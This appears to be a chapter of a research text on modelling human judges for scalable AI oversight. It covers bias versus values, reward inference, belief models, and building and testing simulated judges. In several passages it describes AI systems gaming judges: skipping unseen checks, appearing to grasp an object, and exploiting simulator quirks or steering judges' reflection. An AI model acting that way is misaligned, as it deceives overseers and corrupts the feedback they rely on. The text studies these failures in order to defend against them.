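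## Telling bias apart from values and missing information

A judge model can predict every verdict correctly without showing whether the judge is making a mistake. Suppose an AI writes two answers to the question of how many hours a laptop will run on a full charge. Both give the same correct figure, but one includes extra calculation steps. Judges prefer the longer answer 69% of the time, which is 0.8 in log-odds. They may wrongly take length as a sign of quality. They may value the detail, perhaps because they want to learn the method. Or they may assume that the AI checked the extra steps when it didn't.

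A developer should respond differently in each case. If length misleads judges, the reward shouldn't depend on it. If judges value detail, it should. If they want checked answers, the developer should reward checking, however long the answer is. But the verdicts reveal only a total:

$$0.8 = \beta + v + q\,w$$

Here β is the misleading pull of length, $v$ is the value the judge puts on detail, $w$ is the value of a checked answer, and $q$ is the judge's probability that the AI did the checking. The total fits β = 0.8, $v$ = 0.8, or $w$ = 1 with $q$ = 0.8, with the other terms at zero in each case. No number of these verdicts can therefore distinguish the three explanations. Counterbalancing by moving the extra steps from one answer to the other doesn't help either, because all three explanations predict that judges' preferences will move with the steps.

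### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails for human values. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation.

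Any reward function $R$ can be paired with a planner to fit a person's behaviour, because the planner could ignore $R$ and output the person's policy π. So even an observer who can predict everything a person does can't rule out any account of what the person wants. Acting on a guess is also risky, because whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

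Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running a pair that fits produces the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum. For a judge who always picks the longer answer, they are:

| What the judge wants | How the judge decides |
|---|---|
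| Nothing | Picks the longer answer regardless |
| To pick the longer answer | Does exactly what they want |
| To pick the shorter answer | Does the opposite of what they want |

A sensible account of the judge takes longer to describe than the absurd pairs of wants and planner. It might state that the judge wants correct answers, likes some detail and overrates length by a certain amount, especially when tired. Each bias needs its own numbers, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. Simplicity also can't exclude the reverse of the sensible account, in which the judge wants wrong answers and is very bad at getting them, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs to the description.

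The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments. The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't recover what a judge wants.

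Progress is still possible under this argument if we make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. People attribute biases to each other all the time and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions. Some are easy to defend in AI oversight. An experimenter who asks "Which answer is correct?" and pays for correct verdicts has good reason to assume that judges want to be right. A developer who asks "Which answer do you prefer?" has much less basis for assuming what judges want.

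### Learning biases from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much two such assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some kinds planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Half of the twelve chose their moves partly at random. A neural network had to learn how each agent planned, then infer the rewards in grids where only the agent's behaviour was known.

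One version of the method assumed that the experimenter knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. The other assumed that the agent was close to optimal, so the network began as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adapted. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that someone could collect by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
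| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is rational with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row matters most for judge modelling. When the agents were in fact optimal, the network with neither assumption correctly predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started from the near-optimal assumption. Yet the first network had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. A judge model's accuracy on new verdicts therefore doesn't show that it has separated bias from values.

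Shah and colleagues were not enthusiastic about their own method, because its neural network planned imprecisely. A hand-written planner, which relies on a precise model of the person, did better when that model was right. It scored 98% for optimal agents, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But when those agents' choices became noisy, the model was wrong and the planner scored only 9%.

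### How much a wrong model matters

No judge model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the values inferred with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour.

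The discouraging result is that a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real choice probabilities and still produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

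$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters. $D$ is the average divergence between the real and the assumed choice probabilities, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The more closely the assumed model matched how these people played, the more accurate the inferences about where they were trying to land.

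This doesn't help with the laptop answers. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits best, and treat identifiability as a separate problem. Here, shifting weight from β to $v$ changes no choice probability, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. They also measure errors in the reward parameters rather than in the AI's resulting behaviour, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. Training an AI against a judge may well create such an environment.

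Other work looks at which modelling errors lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour can be wrong without causing such conclusions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats that question together with identifiability. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an example that closely resembles the preference for length. A shopper can't evaluate the cheaper of two packages and picks the other. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they describe, such a mistake pushes the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants.

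A bias that the modeller understands can even help reveal what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Feedback on what the judge believes

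*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with judges who are wrong about what the AI did. It starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary RLHF treats this as approval of putting the hand in front of the ball, but a developer who knows what the people believed can treat it as approval of grasping.

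A human belief model, in Lang and Forré's sense, has four parts. It lists the features the judge cares about, such as detail and checking. It specifies how much of each feature an outcome really has, and how much the judge believes it has after seeing the evidence. It also includes any restrictions on the judge's values that the developer knows in advance. The true value of an outcome $x$ and the judge's feedback on an observation $o$ are then

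$$G(x) = \sum_k v_k\, f_k(x) \qquad\qquad F(o) = \sum_k v_k\, b_k(o)$$

where $v_k$ is the value of feature $k$, $f_k$ is the amount really present and $b_k$ is the amount the judge believes is present. The same values appear in both sums, so feedback based on false beliefs can still reveal what the judge would think of the real outcome.

This covers only some of the ways length can mislead. If extra steps make the judge believe that an answer is more accurate, the model can include that as a mistaken belief. But if the judge favours longer text without believing anything about it, the model cannot represent this tendency separately and treats it as a value.

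### Two outcomes that look the same

In the laptop example, the AI either checked its steps or didn't, and the long answer reads the same in both cases. Suppose the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI checked, and β is zero. A short answer has neither extra detail nor checking, so its value is zero. The judge's feedback on the long answer is $v + 0.8w = 0.8$, which many values fit:

| Value of detail, $v$ | Value of checking, $w$ | Feedback | True value if checked | True value if not checked |
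|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

A standard reward model gives both outcomes 0.8. If checking takes any effort, training will teach the AI to skip it.

Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences between the true value function and all the others that fit the same feedback. To find it, the developer looks for changes $d_k$ to the values that leave all feedback the same, and works out what they do to real outcomes:

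$$\text{ambiguity} = \Big\{\sum_k d_k f_k \;:\; \sum_k d_k\, b_k(o) = 0 \text{ for every } o\Big\}$$

Here, raising $w$ by 1 and lowering $v$ by 0.8 leaves the feedback unchanged, but it makes a checked answer worth 0.2 more and an unchecked one worth 0.8 less.

Now suppose the experimenter labels some of the long answers "The AI did not check these steps", and the judge's log-odds for those answers fall to 0.3. Then $v$ is 0.3 and $w$ is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A long answer is worth 0.925 if the AI checked its steps and 0.3 if it didn't. The judge is still wrong about unlabelled answers, but a developer with records of what the AI did can now score them correctly.

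The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of features that the judge has at some point believed in. Lang and Forré call such a model complete. With features written as (detail, checking), the checked answer is (1, 1). The judge believed (1, 0.8) for the unlabelled answer and (1, 0) for the labelled one, and 1.25 times the first minus 0.25 times the second is (1, 1).

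In their example, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a program, and the resulting feedback fits a value function that rewards security flaws. Adding one program in which the reviewer does notice such a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses the first one. Judges can therefore make mistakes, but they have to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time, because a flaw that no judge ever sees doesn't affect the feedback. The developer also has to know when the judges noticed a problem.

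The calculation also requires knowing the judge's beliefs. If the developer assumed that the judge thought the chance of checking was 50% instead of 80%, the same two measurements would give $w$ = 1, and a checked answer would seem to be worth 1.3.

### Belief model covering

Nobody has an exact list of the features in a judge's head, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to have one. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the true values and the feedback for any values the judge might hold. If a complete model covers the judge's, fitting it to the feedback gives the right values, even if its features differ from the judge's.

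For example, the judge may think in terms of "care", while the developer's model has separate features for repeating a calculation and testing the result. The developer's model covers the judge's if care is a fixed weighted sum of those two features, both in reality and in the judge's beliefs. Coverage fails if a polite tone makes the judge see more care, but the developer's model of the judge's beliefs includes no more repeated calculation or testing.

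A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so adding features to be safe can make the values harder to recover. Restricting which values the model allows can compensate for this. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person watches a hand press a button, but mirror-image positions look identical from their angle. The model is ambiguous if it lets the two positions have different values, and requiring the values to be equal removes the ambiguity.

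Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of the model would stand in for the judge's beliefs. This could be the same model restricted to what the judge sees, the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. Instructing a model to think like an evaluator may change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts internally.

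*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also treats people's beliefs and interpretations as hidden from the AI. It argues that a reward model whose only input is the current observation can have the wrong form, because the same text can follow different histories. Estimating the hidden state helps only if the estimates are accurate enough and there are enough preferences to learn from.

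### Experiments that separate the explanations

For the laptop answers, an experimenter could vary what judges know about the checking and what they are supposed to reward. If only one explanation were true, the extra steps would have these effects on a judge's log-odds:

| What the experimenter tells the judge | Length misleads | Judge values detail | Judge assumes checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
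| The AI did not check | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only correctness counts | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Several causes can also act together. If length contributes 0.1, detail 0.2 and assumed checking 0.5, the four effects would be 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each comparison depends on an assumption that could be false.

Telling judges a hidden fact tests for false beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly changed which of its behaviours they preferred. But judges who are told that the AI didn't check may not believe the experimenter, or may take the statement as a hint to reject the answer. Telling other judges that the AI did check helps to reveal such a reaction. The results match the earlier estimates of $v$ and $w$ if the effect of length is 0.3 for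 judges told that the AI didn't check and 0.925 for judges told that it did.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar test in a poker game. Alice bets against Bob, either because she wants his money and thinks she has the better hand, or because she wants to flatter him and thinks she will lose. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would seem to reveal her motive, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even this inference relies on many assumptions about how people act on what they want.

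In tasks with ground truth, the experimenter can fix the judges' goal by paying them only for correct verdicts. This resembles the use of known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment and has the same weakness, which is that it assumes people have the same biases in tasks with known rewards as in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different subjects. For example, length may mislead a judge in arithmetic but not in medicine.

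When an experimenter counterbalances length between right and wrong answers, length no longer indicates correctness within the experiment. If longer answers are more often correct in ordinary use, a judge who relies on length is following a sensible rule and will look biased only because the experiment removed that correlation. The modeller should also measure how well length predicts correctness in the answers judges normally see.

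Asking judges to reconsider can help separate values from bias. An experimenter could show a judge that they chose the longer answer in 14 of 20 pairs and ask whether they want to keep those verdicts. A judge who says "I like to see the working" is endorsing a value, while one who changes the verdicts is treating the pattern as a mistake. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. Revised verdicts may therefore depend on which argument the judge read last. Giving different judges the arguments in different orders would show how stable the revisions are. But a stable revision could still be wrong, and treating it as more authoritative than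 the first verdict is a normative assumption.

### Questions without agreed answers

These methods are weakest where oversight most needs them, on questions whose answers can't be checked. Suppose an AI writes a long report arguing that an honesty test shows a new model is safe, and judges prefer it to a shorter, more doubtful report. The experimenter can tell judges which of the described analyses the AI really ran, but not whether the test predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere, because nobody knows. The experimenter can also instruct judges to consider only correctness, but can't pay them for correct verdicts or find out whether longer reports are more often right. Irving's ε assumption has the same limitation.

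Judges can still reflect on their verdicts, but a judge who couldn't spot the flaw in a report may not spot it on a second reading. An AI that supplies the arguments for the judge to reflect on can steer the revision as well as the original verdict.

A developer can still work out how much the missing information matters. Suppose judges know that the AI ran none of the extra analyses, and length still adds 0.3 to their log-odds for the long report. The extra length should then count for between 0 and 0.3, depending on how much of that effect is bias. If the short report is ahead by 0.5 on other grounds, it wins anywhere in that range. If it is ahead by only 0.1, the result depends on how much of the judges' preference for long reports should count, and the developer can't determine that from the verdicts and has to decide it some other way.

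## Building and testing a simulated judge

Training AIs to debate takes far more verdicts than people can give. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 debates per step needs 256,000 verdicts. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged 11 minutes, and at that rate the run would need about 47,000 hours of judging. A developer with a judge model can use it as a simulated judge instead.

Some developers want a simulated judge to give correct verdicts. Others want it to give the verdicts people would give, for example to find out which arguments would mislead people. A simulated judge can be too accurate for this second purpose, because it won't be misled by arguments that mislead people.

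### Running a fitted equation

The simplest simulated judge is an equation. In the painting debate, the judge who added up weighted cues reached a total of −0.2 for side A, which corresponds to a 45% chance of picking A. A program simulates that judge by picking A at random 45% of the time. With a multilevel model, the program can also draw new weights for each simulated judge, so length sways some of them more than others.

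The developer can read the weights and work out in advance what an AI would exploit. But the equation uses only features that someone has measured, so a person or a language model has to read every new speech and code its evidence, citations and tone. An AI can exploit this step too, for example by inventing footprints if the coder counts any mention of a footprint as physical evidence. If the developer wants to run the equation on questions without known answers, it also can't include a term for which side is right, such as γT in the earlier regression.

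### Prompting a language model to play a judge

A language model can read the speeches itself. The usual way to make it resemble a particular person is to describe that person in the prompt. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges in age, gender, education, politics, type of home area and beliefs about COVID-19, then had it judge the same claims.

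| Judge | Right after the debate | Agreed with the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | |
| Language model without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| Language model with personas | 77.3% or 78.5% | 66.1% |

The 78.5% is for debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona. Rahman and colleagues see these results as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI. In debate, though, personas did not make the model imitate people better. The persona judges were more accurate than the people they were meant to imitate and agreed with them slightly less often than the plain model did. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

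A much larger test also found little benefit from personas. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability language models assigned to each person's actual responses, with and without details such as age, nationality and education. The details made almost no difference (effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). This test measured how well models predict individuals, so personas may still make a simulated population look more realistic.

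The choice of language model matters too, because Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people, whether it trained them to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The gap between raw and instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. They suggest that raw models learn human heuristics from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Liu, Geng and colleagues had already reported that language models overestimate how rational people are. A developer who prompts the latest chatbot to act like an ordinary judge should therefore expect it to make too few human mistakes.

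### Giving a model a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested language models as judges on the same science questions it gave to people. In one condition, the prompt did not tell the models what to believe. In another, it gave half the models a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one.

| Model | No induced belief, before and after debate | Induced beliefs, before and after debate |
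|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly without induced beliefs, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did with them. Models without induced beliefs were poor stand-ins for the human judges because they already knew most of the answers, whereas people started at 41.3%.

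Inducing a false belief in a model can match its starting point to that of a person who holds the belief, but it doesn't make the model respond to argument as that person would. People who began with a false general view were more than twice as accurate after a debate. With an induced false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%. One possible reason is that a model treats "you believe X" as an instruction to keep defending X, while a person who believes X can be persuaded otherwise.

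Carro and colleagues also tried stronger methods on three small open models, including one that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it maintain a belief. With all the methods combined, the models' initial answers matched the intended belief 79% of the time, but debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three. A developer who checked only whether the models had adopted the intended belief would have missed this.

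### Training a language model on human decisions

A third method is to train the language model on records of what people chose. The best-known example is Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which is based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Its training data, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and scored the model only on the words that recorded a person's choice, so Centaur learned to predict people's responses and not to write the experiments' instructions.

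Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 on people who weren't in its training data. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to a probability of 64% for each choice made. The untrained Llama model scored 0.58 (56%), and specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

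The main criticism is that Centaur may achieve this without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in people's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer "J". A person would presumably follow that order, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks.

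Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the criticism more widely. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. For each version they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible responses and $L$ is the negative log-likelihood with the reduced or the full text. Without the instructions, $R$ was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders, $R$ fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the history of choices, $R$ was −0.26. The critics were right that such models' predictions depend little on the instructions, but choice history alone can't explain the models' success on most tasks.

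Both results are useful for judge modelling. A developer can't use a simulated judge that ignores instructions to test the effect of telling human judges that only correctness counts. The developer can also run the same check on a simulated judge by blanking out the speeches. If it scores 0.50 on two-choice verdicts with the full debate and 0.52 without the speeches, $R$ is 0.90, so its predictions depend almost entirely on something other than the speeches.

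Other critics question what Centaur explains. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This criticism matters less to a developer who only needs to predict judges' verdicts, as long as the new debates resemble the training data. They may not resemble it if they are written by an AI that is trying to win.

Psych-101 also has no participants who took part in several experiments, so Centaur can't learn how a person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) had 591 people each complete several of twelve tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from a transcript of their choices in another. The model outperformed Centaur on new people, and the improvement depended on giving it the right person's transcript. The gains were small, though.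 When it predicted choices in tasks about learning which option pays best from a different type of task, the score, where lower is better, improved from 0.828 to 0.787. That is equivalent to raising the probability given to people's actual choices from 44% to 46%. Still, a judge's past verdicts look like a better basis for simulating that judge than a list of demographic details.

### Recovering a known judge

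It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, and the first needs no human participants. The developer invents judges with known parameters, generates verdicts from them, fits the model to those verdicts, and checks whether the fitted parameters match the original ones. For example, the invented judges might favour the right answer by 0.62 in log-odds and the side with jargon by 0.35.

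If the estimates are consistently too high or too low over many repetitions, the model or the fitting method has a problem. If they vary widely while their difference stays near 0.27, jargon probably always appeared on the wrong side in the invented debates, and the real experiment will have the same flaw unless someone changes the design.

A language model has no jargon parameter to inspect, so the developer can train it on the invented verdicts, then move jargon from one side to the other in new debates and measure how much its verdicts change. If they shift by only 0.1, training has failed to transfer a bias that was certainly in the data.

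### Predicting new judges, questions and protocols

Next, the simulator has to predict real verdicts that weren't used to build it. The developer should hold back all the verdicts from some judges, then all the verdicts on some questions, then all the verdicts collected under one protocol. Splitting the verdicts at random makes the test too easy, because the same judges and questions end up in both sets.

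A simulator that does well on new judges but badly on new questions has memorised which side people favour on each question. One that fails only on a new protocol may still be useful, but only for the protocol it learned from. Rahman and colleagues found that personas brought the model closer to people in consultancy but not in debate, so performance on a new protocol needs to be checked.

Oh and Gobet found that all fourteen of their trained models beat the best untrained model on the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Larger models transferred better. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, which is larger still, predicted people better than its untrained counterpart on tasks outside its training data. But Psych-101 consists of tasks such as choosing between gambles and remembering lists, so good results on it don't guarantee good predictions of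 how people judge long arguments.

For turn-by-turn models, the simulator should also run on its own earlier answers. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a game in which one of two options usually gives a reward for 50 rounds, and then the odds swap. A rule that repeats the player's last choice predicts nearly every round correctly, but a simulated player who follows it never switches. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama. But when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

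A simulated judge could fail in the same way. If a real judge reports 70% after each of four turns and then 40% after the fifth, a simulated judge that predicts each report by copying the previous one will be right for most of the debate but miss the only turn that changed the real judge's mind.

The choice of statistic can decide whether a simulator passes. In a game that gives people either one or six free choices, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. But Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't change its behaviour with the number of choices left, the effect the game is designed to measure. So it is best to choose the statistics before running the simulation.

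### Comparing the simulator with a second person

A simulator's score for predicting verdicts means little unless we know how predictable people are. Suppose 70% of people pick A in a debate. Two people chosen at random will give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulator that always picks A will match a random person's verdict 70% of the time, but it imitates human judges less well than another person would, because it never produces the minority verdict.

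Log-likelihood avoids this problem. Without information about the individual judge, the best possible prediction for this debate is 70%, which scores 0.611, while guessing 50% scores 0.693. Although a simulator's score of 0.63 looks close to guessing, it represents about 77% of the possible improvement over guessing.

To estimate the best possible score, the experimenter needs several people to judge each debate. The experimenter can also show people a debate and ask them to predict what share of others will pick A. A simulator that predicts less accurately than these people isn't ready to replace them. One that scores above the estimated best may have information about the individual judges, but its training data may also have included the test verdicts.

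Oh and Gobet propose using trained language models to estimate the limit. If a flexible model predicts verdicts much better than take-the-best or a weighted sum, judges are doing something systematic that the simpler rule leaves out. Their models give reliable estimates only on the kinds of task they were trained on.

### Matching people's errors

Two judges can both be right 70% of the time and make completely different mistakes. On two-choice questions, the share of debates that both get wrong follows from how often each is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and how often they agree, $A$:

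$$\text{both wrong} = \frac{1 + A - p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

Applying this calculation to Rahman and colleagues' debates suggests that GPT-4o without a persona and the human judge were wrong together about 14% of the time. People were wrong 29.9% of the time, so the model repeated about 47% of their errors, compared with the 30% expected if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The persona judges repeated only about 30% of people's errors, compared with 22% expected by chance. Making GPT-4o more accurate with personas seems to have removed many of the mistakes it shared with people. These estimates assume that the published accuracy and agreement figures come from the same set of debates.

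The simulator should also make its errors under the same conditions as people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied language models judging solutions to programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped the judge in three of the five model pairings they tested.

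In the other two pairings, the judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues found that, in transcripts where the judge gpt-oss-20B reached the correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, so the judges had little to gain from listening to them.

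The stronger judges may have deferred as well. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that one judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's claims without scrutiny, although the questions that critics got wrong were probably also harder.

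Those figures are close to the 86% and 45% for people who saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The tasks are so different that this could be a coincidence, and matching rates wouldn't show that the judges work in the same way. A better test would be to give people and the simulator the same debates and see whether they accept the same mistakes. The critic should be mistaken in some of the debates, because a simulator could pass by copying a critic who is always right.

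### Reproducing known biases

The next test is whether the simulator shows the same biases that experiments have measured in people. For Liu and colleagues' detective stories, the target is an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a device. A simulator is too rational if it shows no shift, and too easily swayed if it shifts by 30 points. Language models screened the rewrites used in that experiment, so a simulator built on a similar model may pass too easily. New rewrites that no model has screened would be a fairer test.

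The simulator should also fail where people fail. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that Centaur has faced no severe tests, and that it behaves implausibly under simple manipulations because it lacks basic human limits. Making a debate ten times as long would be one such manipulation for a simulated judge. People would forget some of the early speeches, whereas a language model might use all of them. Namazova and colleagues found the opposite problem when they gave Centaur a card-sorting test it hadn't trained on. Centaur made many more errors than people did, often because it kept following a rule after it had changed.

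### Showing people the arguments that beat the simulator

None of the tests so far uses arguments written to fool the simulator. In the last test, the developer trains debaters against the simulator, or uses it to pick the best of many speeches, and then shows the winning arguments to people.

Suppose the wrong side wins 30% of debates before training, whether the judge is the simulator or a person. After training, it wins 60% with the simulator. If it also wins about 60% with people, the AI has found weaknesses that people share with the simulator. If it still wins 30% with people, the AI has learned only errors specific to the simulator. Telling a true rate of 45% from 60% takes roughly 85 people, each judging a different debate, so this test needs far fewer human verdicts than training on them would.

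A simulator that passes every earlier test can still fail this one. For example, it might agree with people about 99% of speeches but accept any speech that contains a certain odd phrase, which occurs in the other 1%. This would hardly affect its score on held-out verdicts. But if an AI writes 100 speeches and the developer keeps the one the simulator rates highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase. Training would make the phrase more common. The AI would then be good at writing speeches the simulator accepts, but no better at being right or at persuading people.

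The test can also miss weaknesses that people have and the simulator lacks, because training against the simulator doesn't reward an AI for finding them. To look for such weaknesses, the developer can have people choose the most persuasive of several speeches for the wrong side, then check whether the simulator also accepts the speeches they chose.

### Retraining the simulator

If the simulator fails, the developer can retrain it on the arguments that fooled it. The image debates of August 2026 show how this can help. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares and had been trained on squares chosen at random. In consultancy, an AI named what was in the image and chose which squares to reveal. When the AI worked at full strength against this judge, which was not retrained, its answers lost 3 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, depending on which of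 six image sets it used.

The judge's own accuracy would have been a misleading guide. On five of the six sets, it rose at first as the AI became more capable, because the AI chose more informative squares, and fell only when the AI was close to full strength. An experimenter who stopped at a moderately capable AI would have concluded that more optimisation helps, so the last test is worth running with AIs of several strengths.

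The experimenters also trained judges while the AI was choosing evidence to persuade them. After each round, the judge learned the true answer and adjusted, and the AI then searched for the best squares to show the updated judge. On handwritten digits, consultancy with such a judge reached about 94% accuracy. When the judge could see the AI's answer, it learned to accept that answer almost every time. Accepting it worked because the judge had also learned to penalise false answers it could detect, which usually made the true answer the AI's best choice.

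A developer who wants a copy of a human judge can use a similar method, but the simulator has to learn from people's verdicts on the new arguments, whereas the image judges learned from true answers. Retraining the simulator on true answers would make it harder to fool than real people, who would still fall for the same arguments. The developer then trains the debaters against the updated simulator, shows people the next set of winning arguments, and repeats the process until the simulator's verdicts stay close to people's on arguments it hasn't seen.

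## Using a judge model to correct verdicts and redesign judging

A developer can use a judge model to correct verdicts, decide which ones to discard, or change how people judge. To correct a verdict, the developer has to know the size and direction of the bias. To discard verdicts, the developer needs to know only which conditions mislead judges, and to change the task, only what triggers the error. A debate protocol that tolerates errors requires the least information, only an upper limit on how often judges are wrong.

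### Correcting a verdict

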